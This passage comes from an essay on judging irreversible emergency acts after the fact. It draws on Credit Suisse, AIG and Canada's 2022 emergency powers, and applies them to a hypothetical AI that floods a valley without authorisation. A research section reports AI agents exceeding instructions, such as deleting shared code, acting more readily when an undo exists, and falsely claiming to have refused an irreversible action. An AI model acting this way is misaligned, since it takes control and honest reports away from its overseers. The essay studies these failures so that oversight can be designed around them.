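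Swiss law lets the government commit money urgently before parliament votes, but only if parliament's Finance Delegation agrees (Finance Delegation of the Federal Assembly, 2023). The six-member delegation agreed to the money for the Credit Suisse rescue. BusinessWorld's *Credit Suisse rescue receives initial snub from Swiss parliament* describes the anger of the almost 250 legislators who had no say.

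Those legislators met on 11 and 12 April. The upper house approved the credits, but the lower house rejected them twice, the second time by 102 votes to 71, according to the Associated Press (2023). A week later the government said that the rejection had no legal effect, because both commitments had been binding since 19 March. Parliament had known this when it voted. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council discusses outcome of extraordinary session* (2023) notes that the finance committees' staff had said the same in March.

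The government had a good argument. If a vote in April could have cancelled the guarantees, UBS could not have relied on them in March, and the takeover would have failed. Some rescues work only because nobody can undo them. But since the April vote could not cancel the guarantees, the six members of the delegation cast parliament's only effective vote.

The April vote is also weak evidence of how the lower house would have voted if Credit Suisse's survival had depended on it. Members who wanted to rebuke the bankers could vote no without risking the bank's collapse. Some of the 102 might have voted differently if that risk had existed.

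The vote to reject the CHF 109 billion had a modest effect. The Swiss Federal Council promised to take it into account when negotiating the details with UBS, as long as this did not endanger the takeover, and to examine whether parliament had enough say in urgent spending. In June 2024 it published a report on emergency law, which Frick describes as an answer to two parliamentary requests. In the report, the Council planned a checklist for drafting future emergency ordinances.

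### The bonds

The government used a lawful procedure for urgent spending to provide the guarantees, so they were not extra-legal. Another part of the rescue is closer to the flood case. On the same Sunday, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. These were "AT1" bonds, which a bank may cancel in a crisis if conditions in the contract are met. The bondholders lost their entire investment, although the bank's shareholders received something in the takeover.

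About 3,000 bondholders challenged the order. On 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked it in a test case (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). The judges held that Credit Suisse had still met its capital requirements, so the contract's conditions for a write-off were not met. They also held that the order had no clear statutory basis and that the emergency provision the government had issued on the day of the order to support it was unconstitutional. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FINMA had argued that its order was a political act that no court could review, but the judges rejected this argument.

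The ruling has not yet returned any money to the bondholders. The court postponed its decision on whether to reverse the write-off. FINMA and UBS appealed, and the Federal Supreme Court put the ruling on hold, so the bonds remain worthless for now (Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). The appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. Other bondholders sued Switzerland in New York for about US$370 million, but Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland* reports that they lost because Switzerland has sovereign immunity there.

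Shareholders have done no better in court. *Credit Suisse/UBS Merger* (Béguin, 2025) reports that the Federal Supreme Court rejected a claim in May 2025 from a couple who had bought shares days before the takeover. The court rejected another shareholder's claim that October, and its written reasons accepted that the conditions for emergency law had existed, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). This is compatible with the bond ruling, because a government can be entitled to arrange an emergency merger without being entitled to do everything else it did that weekend. That is another reason to judge each act separately.

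### What the inquiry added

The PUK had no power to change the rescue, but it could explain why the government had needed emergency law. After 45 meetings and 79 hearings, it reported in December 2024. It blamed the crisis on years of mismanagement at Credit Suisse, but it also criticised the authorities.

In 2016 the Financial Stability Board recommended that countries create a public liquidity backstop, a legal way for the state to support emergency lending to a large bank. By 2018 at the latest, FINMA and the central bank were asking for one, but the government did not settle the outline of a law until spring 2022. A year later it had to create the backstop in a few days, by emergency ordinance.

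FINMA had also allowed Credit Suisse's parent bank to report more capital than it otherwise could have. Without this concession, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5 percent by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The PUK found the concession lawful but unwise, because it had spared the bank from having to raise money when that might have been easier.

This finding complicates the bond ruling. The judges relied on the bank having met its capital requirements, but the parent bank had met them with help from the regulator that later ordered the write-off. Both can be right, because the judges were interpreting a contract and the PUK was assessing supervision. A body that looked only at the Sunday in March would have missed the regulator's part in the emergency.

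In its reply, the Swiss Federal Council welcomed and emphasised the PUK report's positive assessment of how the authorities had handled the crisis. That assessment does not answer the report's criticism of the preceding years.

### An unlawful rescue and no damages

An American case from the 2008 financial crisis shows that even a clear finding of illegality can achieve little. The insurer AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on a Friday that it urgently needed US$13–18 billion. Over the weekend that figure grew to more than US$75 billion. The Federal Reserve lent AIG US$85 billion, and the government took 79.9 percent of its equity in return.

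Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued for more than US$20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders. After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that the Federal Reserve Act did not allow the government to take equity in exchange for its loan to AIG. Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* calls this the first decisive court rebuke of a recent American response to a financial crisis. But Wheeler awarded no damages, because he thought AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shares would have been worthless. By then the government had sold its shares for a gain of at least US$17.6 billion. Wheeler worried that the government could ignore the statute's limits if it never had to pay damages, but he did not resolve that problem.

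Two years later, in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit also vacated the finding of illegality. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to pursue it, and did not decide whether the government's terms were lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

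Wheeler awarded zero because he compared the rescue with no loan at all, and by that measure the shareholders lost nothing. If he had compared it with the same loan on lawful terms, he would have found that they lost most of their stake. His choice is defensible, since nobody had a right to a loan, but it leaves almost no remedy for an unlawful condition attached to a rescue.

The first comparison helps the valley's residents, because their homes would not have flooded if the gates had stayed shut. The government would prefer the second, because it could argue that the minister would certainly have signed if the system had reached her, so the missing signature made no difference. English judges have accepted this kind of argument. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the government had unlawfully detained two foreign nationals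 under a secret policy, but awarded only nominal damages because it could lawfully have detained them anyway.

A ratifying body should reject that argument in the flood case. The statute entitled the valley to an actual decision by a minister, who might have asked about the pumps or demanded an evacuation first. A guess about what she would have done is a poor substitute, especially if it comes from the government that has to pay.

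### Why late judgements go wrong

People who judge an act afterwards know how it turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the result adds nothing to what the decision-maker could have known. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had suffered harm. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

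Those reviewers were experts judging work they did themselves, so engineers reviewing the flood would probably not be immune. The lower house's rejection of the Credit Suisse guarantees in April 2023 may also look more foolish now than it was, because nobody knew then that UBS would end both guarantees in August and that the state would never have to pay out on either.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested it in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent said yes. They told others that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57 percent of this group found the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made little difference.

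The two biases may have opposite effects after the gates open. Outcome bias favours the system because the city survived, but people who know that the levee held may also underestimate how close it came to failing, which would make opening them seem less justified. Neither experiment tested an averted disaster, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. A ratifying body could check for both by copying Caplan's design and giving two groups of engineers from abroad the same records up to the moment the gates opened, but with different endings and the place names removed. If the groups disagree about the decision, the ending is influencing them.

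A late judgement also comes when people have started to depend on the act. French administrative courts long refused to order the demolition of a public work, even if the state had built it unlawfully. An authority could therefore keep an unlawful work by finishing it before its neighbours could sue. In 2003 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, replaced this rule with a test in which judges weigh the drawbacks of demolition against its benefits. Credit Suisse is a partial counterexample, since Swiss judges declared the CHF 16.5 billion write-off unlawful two and a half years after the takeover, but they have not yet had to order anyone to repay the money.

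The city may come to depend on the system's willingness to flood the valley again, though nobody depends on the past flood itself. If developers build on low ground and insurers cut premiums, condemning the flooding two years later will threaten the value of thousands of homes.

### The disaster that never came

The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *FAQ Credit Suisse* (2024) says that the takeover averted serious consequences for the economy at the lowest possible cost to the state. This may well be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened in March 2023 without the takeover. The evidence about AIG is better, because all but one of its directors preferred the loan to bankruptcy at the time.

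A levee is easier to examine than a banking panic because engineers can drill into it, test the soil and calculate how high the river would have risen. But they will usually end up with only a probability that the levee would have failed, and a successful rescue looks the same as an unnecessary one. If the system opens the gates 100 times when the chance of levee failure averages 20 percent, it will flood a valley unnecessarily about 80 times. As long as opening the gates works each time, the city will stay dry all 100 times, and a public that judges by results will think the system has a perfect record.

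Having many systems can make their forecasts easier to check. If thirty river authorities each faced 30 storms a year, there would be 900 storms to study, and the gates would stay shut in most of them. Investigators could check whether levees failed in those storms about as often as the systems had forecast. The check is imperfect because the systems open the gates in the worst storms, leaving only milder ones to study, but a single bank rescue cannot provide this kind of evidence.

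### What refusal can still do

Compensation is the remedy least weakened when an act cannot be undone, because it depends on the residents' loss and does not require anyone to be sorry. The state should pay whether or not the act is ratified, so refusing to ratify it mainly affects who else contributes.

Removing an administrator's powers also works, and is easier with an AI than with a minister, who can appeal to voters or colleagues. In practice, though, a river authority that has dismissed its night-shift engineers may have nobody else who can manage the river.

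Only people and companies can still be punished, but a reviewing body can also stop people from profiting from the act. After the rescue, the Swiss finance ministry ordered Credit Suisse to cancel its top executives' bonuses and to cut those of the next two levels by 50 and 25 percent. A lower court sided with the employees, but in September 2026 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the order. Bloomberg reports that the court said merely postponing the bonuses until UBS no longer needed state aid would create "perverse incentives". With a suitable clause in the contract, a government could similarly refuse to pay a developer any performance fee for the night of the flood without proving that the developer was at fault.

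Refusing to let an act set a precedent may work better with AI than with people. An official can read a condemnation and ignore it, but thirty authorities can change their systems' instructions and disconnect the gates within days. The refusal has to be explicit, because a finding of illegality without consequences can look like permission, as Wheeler's zero award shows. The later dismissal removed even that finding.

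An accurate record outlasts whoever acted. If the residents had already received full compensation and the system no longer existed, that record would be the only thing of value in a refusal to ratify the act.

### When acts come faster than verdicts

Speed can remove the last chance for anyone to refuse while refusal still matters. The Swiss government had four days, which was enough to consult six legislators, but the river system might have only minutes. The flood would be just as irreversible if a human engineer opened the gates, and it would ruin the same 400 homes.

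Scale would make the problem worse, not only more frequent. The bond dispute has lasted more than three and a half years without a final ruling. If each case took that long, two unlawful acts a year across thirty authorities would leave about seven cases open at any time, and nine a year would leave more than thirty. The system would keep making new decisions before anyone had ruled on the old ones, so refusal would lose much of its power to prevent a repetition.

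Faster courts would help. The Swiss jurist Andreas Stöckli suggested, in plädoyer's *Es ist umstritten, ob Notrecht zulässig war* (2023), that people affected by emergency law should be able to go to the Federal Supreme Court in an expedited procedure. A court could then rule early on whether the act was lawful and leave the slower questions about money and blame for later. Until it rules, every authority running the same model should take away its control of the gates and put an engineer back on duty. This will be expensive and may make some cities less safe, so the legislature will have a strong reason to act in less than three years.

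## Can emergency actions be kept reversible until someone has judged them?

A verdict that takes three years does less damage if the act can still be reversed when the verdict arrives. In the flood case, the authority might have been able to put up a temporary barrier along the levee and keep the gates shut while engineers checked the forecast. If an AI administrator takes only steps that can be reversed later, the ratifying body never has to judge an act that can't be undone. Few emergencies can be handled this way, but software engineers have been developing ways to make AI agents' actions reversible and have tested some of them.

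### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the previous state. It is compensable if the previous state can't be restored but someone can make up for the loss at an acceptable cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course partway through a task, similarly treats an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much. Without a limit on cost, almost everything would count as compensable, because a government can promise money for any loss.

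*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the actor must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a medical file that an agency published by mistake fails the last condition, because anyone who read it still knows what it said. Strictly, even reopening a closed motorway fails that condition, so calling the closure reversible means only that the remaining harm is small.

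How reversible an action is also depends on how soon someone reverses it. Suppose an AI that pays welfare benefits freezes a payment because it suspects fraud. If staff release the money the next day, the recipient may not notice. After a month she may have lost her flat, and releasing the payment will not get it back. Opening the gates becomes hard to reverse much sooner. If the water takes forty minutes to reach the first house, an engineer who shuts the gates after ten may still keep most of the valley dry.

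| Act | After ten minutes | After a day | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freezing a benefit payment** | Reversible | Usually reversible | Irreversible if the recipient has lost her home |
| **Closing a motorway** | Reversible | Compensable | Compensable, but expensive |
| **Taking private pumps** | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible if the owner's business has failed |
| **Opening the gates** | Possibly reversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |

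A label such as "reversible" is incomplete without a time limit. The authority should record, for example, that a freeze is reversible until Friday, and treat it as a more serious act after that.

### Undoing an action

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for letting AI systems act first and having people approve the results afterwards. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to check a proposed action, though they concede that the process may matter more for work such as an audit report. The approach might suit a road closure, but not flooding a valley, which can't be undone if people later reject the decision.

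Their software, GoEX, pairs each action with another that reverses it:

1. When the AI model proposes an action, the software looks for a known way to undo it.
2. If there is none, the software asks the model to write one.
3. For databases and files, it can first test the pair on a small copy.
4. After the action, a person inspects the result and either keeps it or undoes it.
5. The software records whether the undo worked, for future use.

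Patil and colleagues say that this allows the model to be wrong at most once. One mistake is acceptable when sending a chat message but not when operating a river gate. Developers who need a guarantee can write the list of undo actions themselves and forbid everything else.

GoEX can also save the earlier state and return to it, which is more reliable but takes more storage and computing. An experiment in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) supports saving a copy. Researchers changed an AI agent's instructions, hid the old ones, and asked a model to write an undo. Restoring a saved copy brought back the agent's original behaviour, but the undo did not. They tested only three undos, all similar, but a river authority should still keep a copy of its system before anyone retrains it.

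### Holding an action back

Software can also delay the irreversible part of a task, a technique engineers call staged commitment. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The agent works on a private copy of the files, while outgoing actions such as messages wait in a queue. The system then checks the task as a whole, including where the information in each message came from and whether the agent had authority to send it. If the task passes, the system updates the real files and releases the queued actions. Otherwise it discards both the changes and the queued actions.

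An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 risky test tasks. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of these actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, around the kinds of risk that Cordon was meant to catch, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. In a separate test of recovery from a bad step, the agent could continue its work in all 15 trials with Cordon. It could not continue in any trial with the restore command of Git, a standard tool for tracking file versions, and a median of 73 differences remained.

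Cordon cannot take back a message after releasing it. For the river, staging would mean doing everything short of opening the gates. The system could calculate how far to open them, warn the valley and fill in the minister's order, leaving only the signature. This would save time, but if no minister answered, the command would stay in the queue while the city flooded.

### Limits and expiry

For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the possible damage in advance. A user might let an assistant read email but not send it, or let it order a pizza that could go to the wrong address but not give it access to the bank. Limits can also apply to quantity. In one Cordon test, an agent was allowed to delete files in a folder, but the software blocked the deletion because it covered too many files at once. A benefits agency could similarly limit its AI to freezing fifty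 payments at a time.

Automatic expiry is modeled on emergency powers, such as Ackerman's proposal that an emergency should end unless the legislature votes to extend it. An AI administrator would report its act immediately, starting a clock it could not reset. The act would expire unless a ratifying body confirmed it in time. Silence would count as refusal, as it does after two weeks in German agency law. The deadline should come before the act becomes more serious, so a payment freeze should expire within days.

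The system must not be able to renew its own act when it expires, because it could otherwise extend a one-day freeze indefinitely. Confirmation should only allow the act to continue, so that the reviewing body can still find later that starting it was unlawful. Some acts are dangerous to end automatically. For example, a flood barrier should not come down during a storm because a committee lacked a quorum, so control should pass to an engineer at the deadline instead. Expiry also cannot undo a completed act, such as flooding land.

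### How well do AI agents recover?

The test closest to running infrastructure involves STRATUS, a group of AI agents that repair cloud computing services. Kang, Cho and colleagues explain in *POLAR* (2026) that STRATUS saves the state before each repair and keeps a list of its actions, which a separate agent can reverse. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS's repairs succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as those of earlier agents on two benchmarks.

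Agents do much worse when they cannot tell whether an action took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a remote system carries out a command but the confirmation gets lost. Agents completed 83.5 percent of tasks under normal conditions. When an agent could normally do the task, it recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7 percent of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53 percent of trials, for example by charging a customer twice.

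The main tests used two small models, so larger ones may recover more often, although Sah and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. The remedy depended mostly on systems outside the agent. On two payment tasks where the receiving server could recognise a repeated request, agents that labelled their requests recovered every time. A river authority should therefore build this check into the gate controls rather than rely on the AI to remember what it has done.

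Results from everyday use look worse. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery features in 38 AI agent tools. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure; 10 were unclear. Undo features fully recovered the work in 1 of 15 reports. In one case, a user undid an agent's bad edit and lost his own unsaved changes too. People mostly write such reports when something breaks, so these figures are not failure rates. But none of the 38 tools could compensate for what an agent had already done in other organisations' systems, and most public administration consists of such actions.

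All of this evidence comes from software, where it is often easy to save an exact copy of the earlier state, which is impossible with something physical like a river. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to the physical world in their second most serious class, and recommend that an agent ask permission for each one.

### A barrier first, or the gates now?

A calculation with invented numbers, on a different scale from the earlier one, shows when a weaker, reversible step is worth taking. Flooding the city counts as a loss of 100, flooding the valley as a loss of 8, and using a temporary barrier as a loss of 1. The barrier has a 0.9 chance of holding while engineers check the forecast, which is right with probability p.

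If the forecast is right and the barrier holds, the minister signs the order and the authority opens the gates, at a cost of 8. If the forecast is right and the barrier fails, the city floods. If the forecast is wrong, the only cost is the barrier. The expected cost of trying the barrier first is therefore

1 + p × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 100) = 1 + 17.2p.

Opening the gates at once causes a loss of 8 whether or not the forecast is right. The barrier is better when 1 + 17.2p is less than 8, or when p is below about 0.41. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the system would open the gates whenever p was above 0.08. A barrier that fails one time in ten therefore raises the probability needed to justify flooding the valley from 0.08 to about 0.41.

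The system could also add a fixed penalty for an unauthorised irreversible act, like the penalty for breaking the law discussed earlier. If the penalty is 3, opening the gates without authority costs 11 in total, and the barrier is better up to a p of about 0.58. At p = 0.5, the barrier's expected cost is 9.6, so the penalty changes the better choice from opening the gates, which would otherwise cost 8, to using the barrier. The legislature should set the penalty.

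Trying the barrier first is safer for the valley but riskier for the city than opening the gates at once. At p = 0.3, it cuts the valley's chance of flooding from certainty to 27 percent but raises the city's from zero to 3 percent. People in the city could fairly ask who accepted that risk for them.

The threshold also depends heavily on how reliable the barrier and the engineers are. If the barrier holds only half the time, the first threshold falls from 0.41 to about 0.13. If it holds 90 percent of the time but the engineers wrongly dismiss one correct forecast in ten, the threshold is about 0.27. A system that overestimates its barrier will wait too long, so the authority should test the barrier well before anyone needs it.

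### When a weaker step is not enough

Some disasters leave no time for a weaker step. If the levee will fail in ten minutes, nobody can put up a barrier, and the system has to choose between obeying the statute and flooding the valley. Other measures, such as the Credit Suisse guarantees, work only because they are irreversible.

Reversible steps can also become permanent while people are deciding whether to undo them. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a colleague making a later change to it. Restoring the saved original erased the colleague's work in every test. Merging the changes preserved her work if she had edited a different paragraph, but if both had edited the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. Public decisions have the same problem. By the time a court orders the authority to return the pumps, a hospital may depend on them, and returning them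 would harm people who had nothing to do with the original act.

A reversible step also uses up time that can't be recovered. If the only crews who could have evacuated the valley put up the barrier instead, the valley goes without an evacuation even if the barrier comes down the next morning. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the related point that one irreversible action early in a task can limit every later correction. The system should therefore judge a whole plan by its least reversible step, as POLAR does. POLAR is a safety check that scores each action from 0 to 1 for how recoverable it is and gives the plan the lowest of those scores.

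### Who decides what counts as reversible?

An AI may also misclassify an action, and people find the classification difficult too. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, one reviewer, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 software tools and agreed with the existing label for only 75. He judged 67 of the others harder to reverse than the label implied. Much of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. The reviewer co-wrote the study, so this is weak evidence about which labels were right, but it shows that a label can depend on a lot of judgement that isn't visible in it.

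A system has an incentive to call an action reversible if that label allows it to act. The authority should therefore classify the important actions in advance, with help from people who would suffer if a label were wrong. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any unrecognised action as irreversible, which is a sensible default.

Strict classification can make agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and had it block any action that scored below 0.8. Performance improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and stronger models often did worse. The tests measured how well agents completed tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented, so the harm prevented may have justified the lost performance. In an emergency, though, POLAR could block the action that would have saved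 the city.

### Does an undo button invite too much action?

AI agents sometimes do more than people want even when no undo is available. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. An undo option may make this worse. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named customer's reservation when the search reported two matches but showed only one. The agent should then look at the second reservation or ask which one the user meant. When the researchers told 13 agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record, agents that had previously held back acted more often.

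Zhao and colleagues accept that an agent may act despite such a doubt if it tells the user while the action is still reversible. This is close to Gross's requirement that officials admit what they have done. But of the 12 agents that acted, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The newest models were more careful in the main experiment and never acted when the search reported a second match, but the researchers did not give them the undo tool, so it is unclear whether having it would make them more willing to act.

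*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A ratifying body that relied on that claim would not know there was anything to judge. The notice that starts the expiry clock should therefore come from the gate controls or the payment system, not from the AI.

Acting more often can be right. In the barrier calculation, the expected loss from doing nothing is 100p, so the barrier is worth using once p is above about 0.012. A well-designed system would put up a barrier in many storms in which it would never have opened the gates. That is fine if the loss from using the barrier really is only 1 each time.

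The danger is greater when reviewers cannot keep up. Suppose the benefits AI freezes 1,000 payments a day because each freeze is reversible, but staff can review only 200. If freezes never expire, 24,000 will be unreviewed after thirty days, and some of the people whose payments were frozen first will already be losing their homes. If freezes expire after a day, the other 800 people get their money back, but the AI can freeze their payments again the next morning on a slightly different suspicion. The agency should therefore also limit new freezes to the number its staff can review before they expire.

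## How could several bodies share the judgement?

Even with expiry dates and undo tools, someone has to judge some acts afterwards, such as flooding the valley. No single body does the whole job well, so a government could divide it among several. Canada did this after its government used emergency powers against protesters in 2022, and the bodies disagreed.

### One emergency before several bodies

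For about three weeks in January and February 2022, truckers and others protesting Covid-19 restrictions filled the streets around Parliament in Ottawa, while trucks jammed several border crossings. On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since it became law in 1988. The government used it to restrict public assemblies and tell banks to freeze some protesters' assets, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). The government has always claimed that the Act gave it these powers, so nobody in Canada has had to decide whether to forgive an admitted breach.

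The House of Commons' *Vote No. 32* (2022) records that members voted 185 to 151 on 21 February to "confirm the declaration" of an emergency. A vote against would have ended the powers that day but would not have made their earlier use unlawful. The minority government needed the New Democrats' votes, and CTV News' *House of Commons passes Emergencies Act motion after fractious debate* reports that their leader promised to withdraw support once the measures were no longer necessary. He seems to have judged whether the powers were still useful more than whether the cabinet had been entitled to them. The government gave up the powers two days after the vote, before the Senate had voted.

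The Act also required a public inquiry, though its conclusions had no legal effect. Its head, Judge Paul Rouleau, concluded in February 2023 that the cabinet had met the legal threshold. He did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming" and said reasonable people could disagree, according to CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023). He also found the restriction on assemblies reasonable, though a "close call", as Policy Options reports.

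In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled the other way, holding that the government had not met the Act's requirements. He sympathised with the ministers, though, and said that in their place he "may have agreed" that using the Act was necessary (Canadian Lawyer's *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*). The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his ruling, finding that the government had exceeded its powers and infringed the rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

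The case is still open. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Deadlines for written arguments run until May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date. The final ruling on the powers, which lasted nine days, will therefore come more than five years after they ended.

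### Why the answers differed

The Commons vote and the court rulings are compatible, because members can think a power is useful even if the law does not provide it. Mosley made the same distinction in his remark about the ministers. But Rouleau and the judges answered nearly the same question, which was whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe there was an emergency of the kind the Act describes.

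They disagreed mainly about how much evidence that required. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by a lawyer who assisted one of the challengers, explains that the government needed grounds to believe there was a threat of serious violence. The appeal judges refused to count economic damage from the blockades as violence. They found little hard evidence of such a threat apart from a cache of weapons near one border crossing, and noted that police had cleared most of the blockades without using the Act.

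The government argued on appeal that Mosley had relied on hindsight and on too wide a range of evidence, according to Law360 Canada's *Division of Powers*. That is a reasonable worry about any late judgement, but the appeal judges also criticised the cabinet for failing to get information at the time. Canada's security service had advised that the Ottawa blockade did not threaten national security. A memo to the prime minister then promised a more detailed threat assessment "under separate cover", but the official who prepared it later told Rouleau's inquiry that no such written assessment existed.

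The judges could use that testimony only because they rejected a technical argument. The government argued that the governor general, who formally issues such declarations on the cabinet's advice, had made the decision, so the court should see only the papers that reached her. The appeal judges called this a fiction. The court then used the inquiry's evidence to help contradict the inquiry's conclusion. Without the inquiry, the judges might never have learned that the assessment was missing.

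Goldenberg, in *Rouleau's Overreach*, argues that Commissioner Rouleau should never have given an opinion on whether the legal threshold for the declaration was met. The Act calls for an inquiry into "the circumstances that led to the declaration" and the measures taken, which Goldenberg reads as a request for facts. The Canadian Bar Association had proposed the inquiry to help Parliament hold the government to account, and the Act does not require the head of the inquiry to be a lawyer. Rouleau accepted that he could not rule on whether the declaration was lawful, but said he could judge whether it was appropriate. Goldenberg sees no real difference between the two questions, because Rouleau answered the second by applying the legal test.

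Goldenberg's law firm now represents the government in the Supreme Court, but he was criticising a finding in the government's favour. He also warned that the inquiry and the court might contradict each other, and they did within a year. But without Rouleau's opinion, the public would have waited until 2024 for any independent view of the declaration.

### Five questions, not one

Ratifying or condemning an AI administrator's act involves at least five questions, and different bodies can answer them:

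1. **What happened?** This covers the forecast, the alternatives and the calls to the minister.
2. **Does the act stand in law?** A court can say whether the authority had the power to act, and a legislature can decide whether to ratify an act that it could have authorised.
3. **Who is to blame?** The minister, the developer and the authority each need a separate finding.
4. **Who gets compensation?** The answer depends mainly on who suffered a loss.
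5. **Does the AI keep its authority?** This concerns future storms, although the last one provides much of the evidence.

Canada has largely answered the first question, and its courts are still answering the second. The third has no formal answer. The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* requires an inquiry into the circumstances and the measures taken, but no section requires anyone to assign blame. Eyre, writing from the challengers' side in *Trudeau's ultimate overreach*, says that none of the people responsible will go to jail or face other sanctions. She hopes a Supreme Court ruling would at least make politicians think twice.

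The Act's approach to the fourth question is more useful for AI. Under the compensation rules published by the Government of Canada, ministers and officials who act in good faith are not personally liable, but the state is. A minister must award reasonable compensation for losses caused by anything done "or purported to be done" under the Act, which seems to include measures that a court later finds unlawful. After paying, the state takes over the compensated person's claims against anyone else responsible, which in the flood case could include the developer.

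The Canadian scheme's one serious drawback is that claimants must first sign away their right to sue the state. A family in temporary housing might give up a stronger claim because they need money immediately. The flood scheme should instead deduct whatever it has paid from any later damages.

The fifth question is separate from blame. A system might have been right to open the gates but have made so many bad forecasts in other storms that it should lose control of the gates. It might also have been wrong only because of an instruction that engineers can correct in an afternoon.

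### Four kinds of body compared

| | Legislature | Courts | Independent commission | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days, if it has to meet | Often years | Months to a year | Months, once it has the facts |
| **Independence** | Weak if the minister's party controls it | Strong | Depends on who appoints it | Strong if selection and briefing are fair |
| **Technical competence** | Weak without its own experts | Moderate, through expert witnesses | Strong | Weak without a good briefing |
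| **Power over legal effect** | Can ratify, indemnify or change the law | Can declare acts unlawful and award damages | None | Usually none |
| **Protection of those harmed** | Weak for a small minority | Strong for people with standing | Indirect, through the evidence it finds | Depends on who its members are |

No body in the table is strong on every criterion, so combining them makes sense. But Cohen and colleagues warn that extra procedures, even ones meant to widen participation, can favour people who already have money and lawyers. A developer can send a legal team to every hearing, while a flooded family cannot take that much time off work. The bodies should therefore share one file of evidence, let residents testify once on video, and pay for a lawyer to represent the valley throughout.

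### A sequence for the flood case

The following timetable gives most of the work to whichever body is best at it. The deadlines run from the night of the flood.

| Deadline | Who does what | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| **That night** | The gate controls alert the accident investigator, and all thirty authorities give engineers control of their gates | The AI's access ends automatically |
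| **7 days** | The legislature pays for housing and votes on acts still in progress, such as keeping the pumps | Those acts end, or pass to an engineer if stopping is unsafe |
| **30 days** | An independent assessor makes first payments to residents | Each household receives a fixed sum |
| **3 months** | A court rules on whether the authority had the power to do each act | The acts remain unauthorised |
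| **9 months** | The investigator reports the facts | The evidence goes to the legislature and the valley's experts |
| **12 months** | An assembly of people from other rivers gives its verdict on whether opening the gates was wrong and who deserves blame | The legislature proceeds without it |
| **14 months** | The legislature votes separately on each act, on the minister and on the AI's future | Nothing is ratified, and the AI stays locked out |

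Payments come early because they don't depend on the cause of the flood. The court can rule before the investigator reports, because it only needs to know what the statute required and whether anyone signed an order. Questions about necessity, damages and crime can wait. The legislature decides only urgent matters at first, so that fear doesn't influence the later votes.

The timetable is optimistic. Canada's Act allows 360 days for the inquiry's report, and the first full court ruling took nearly two years. Hydrologists may also need a dry season to examine the levee. The investigator should be able to extend the deadline once, by three months, after publishing the findings so far. The later deadlines would move too, but the payments would continue.

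### If the verdicts conflict

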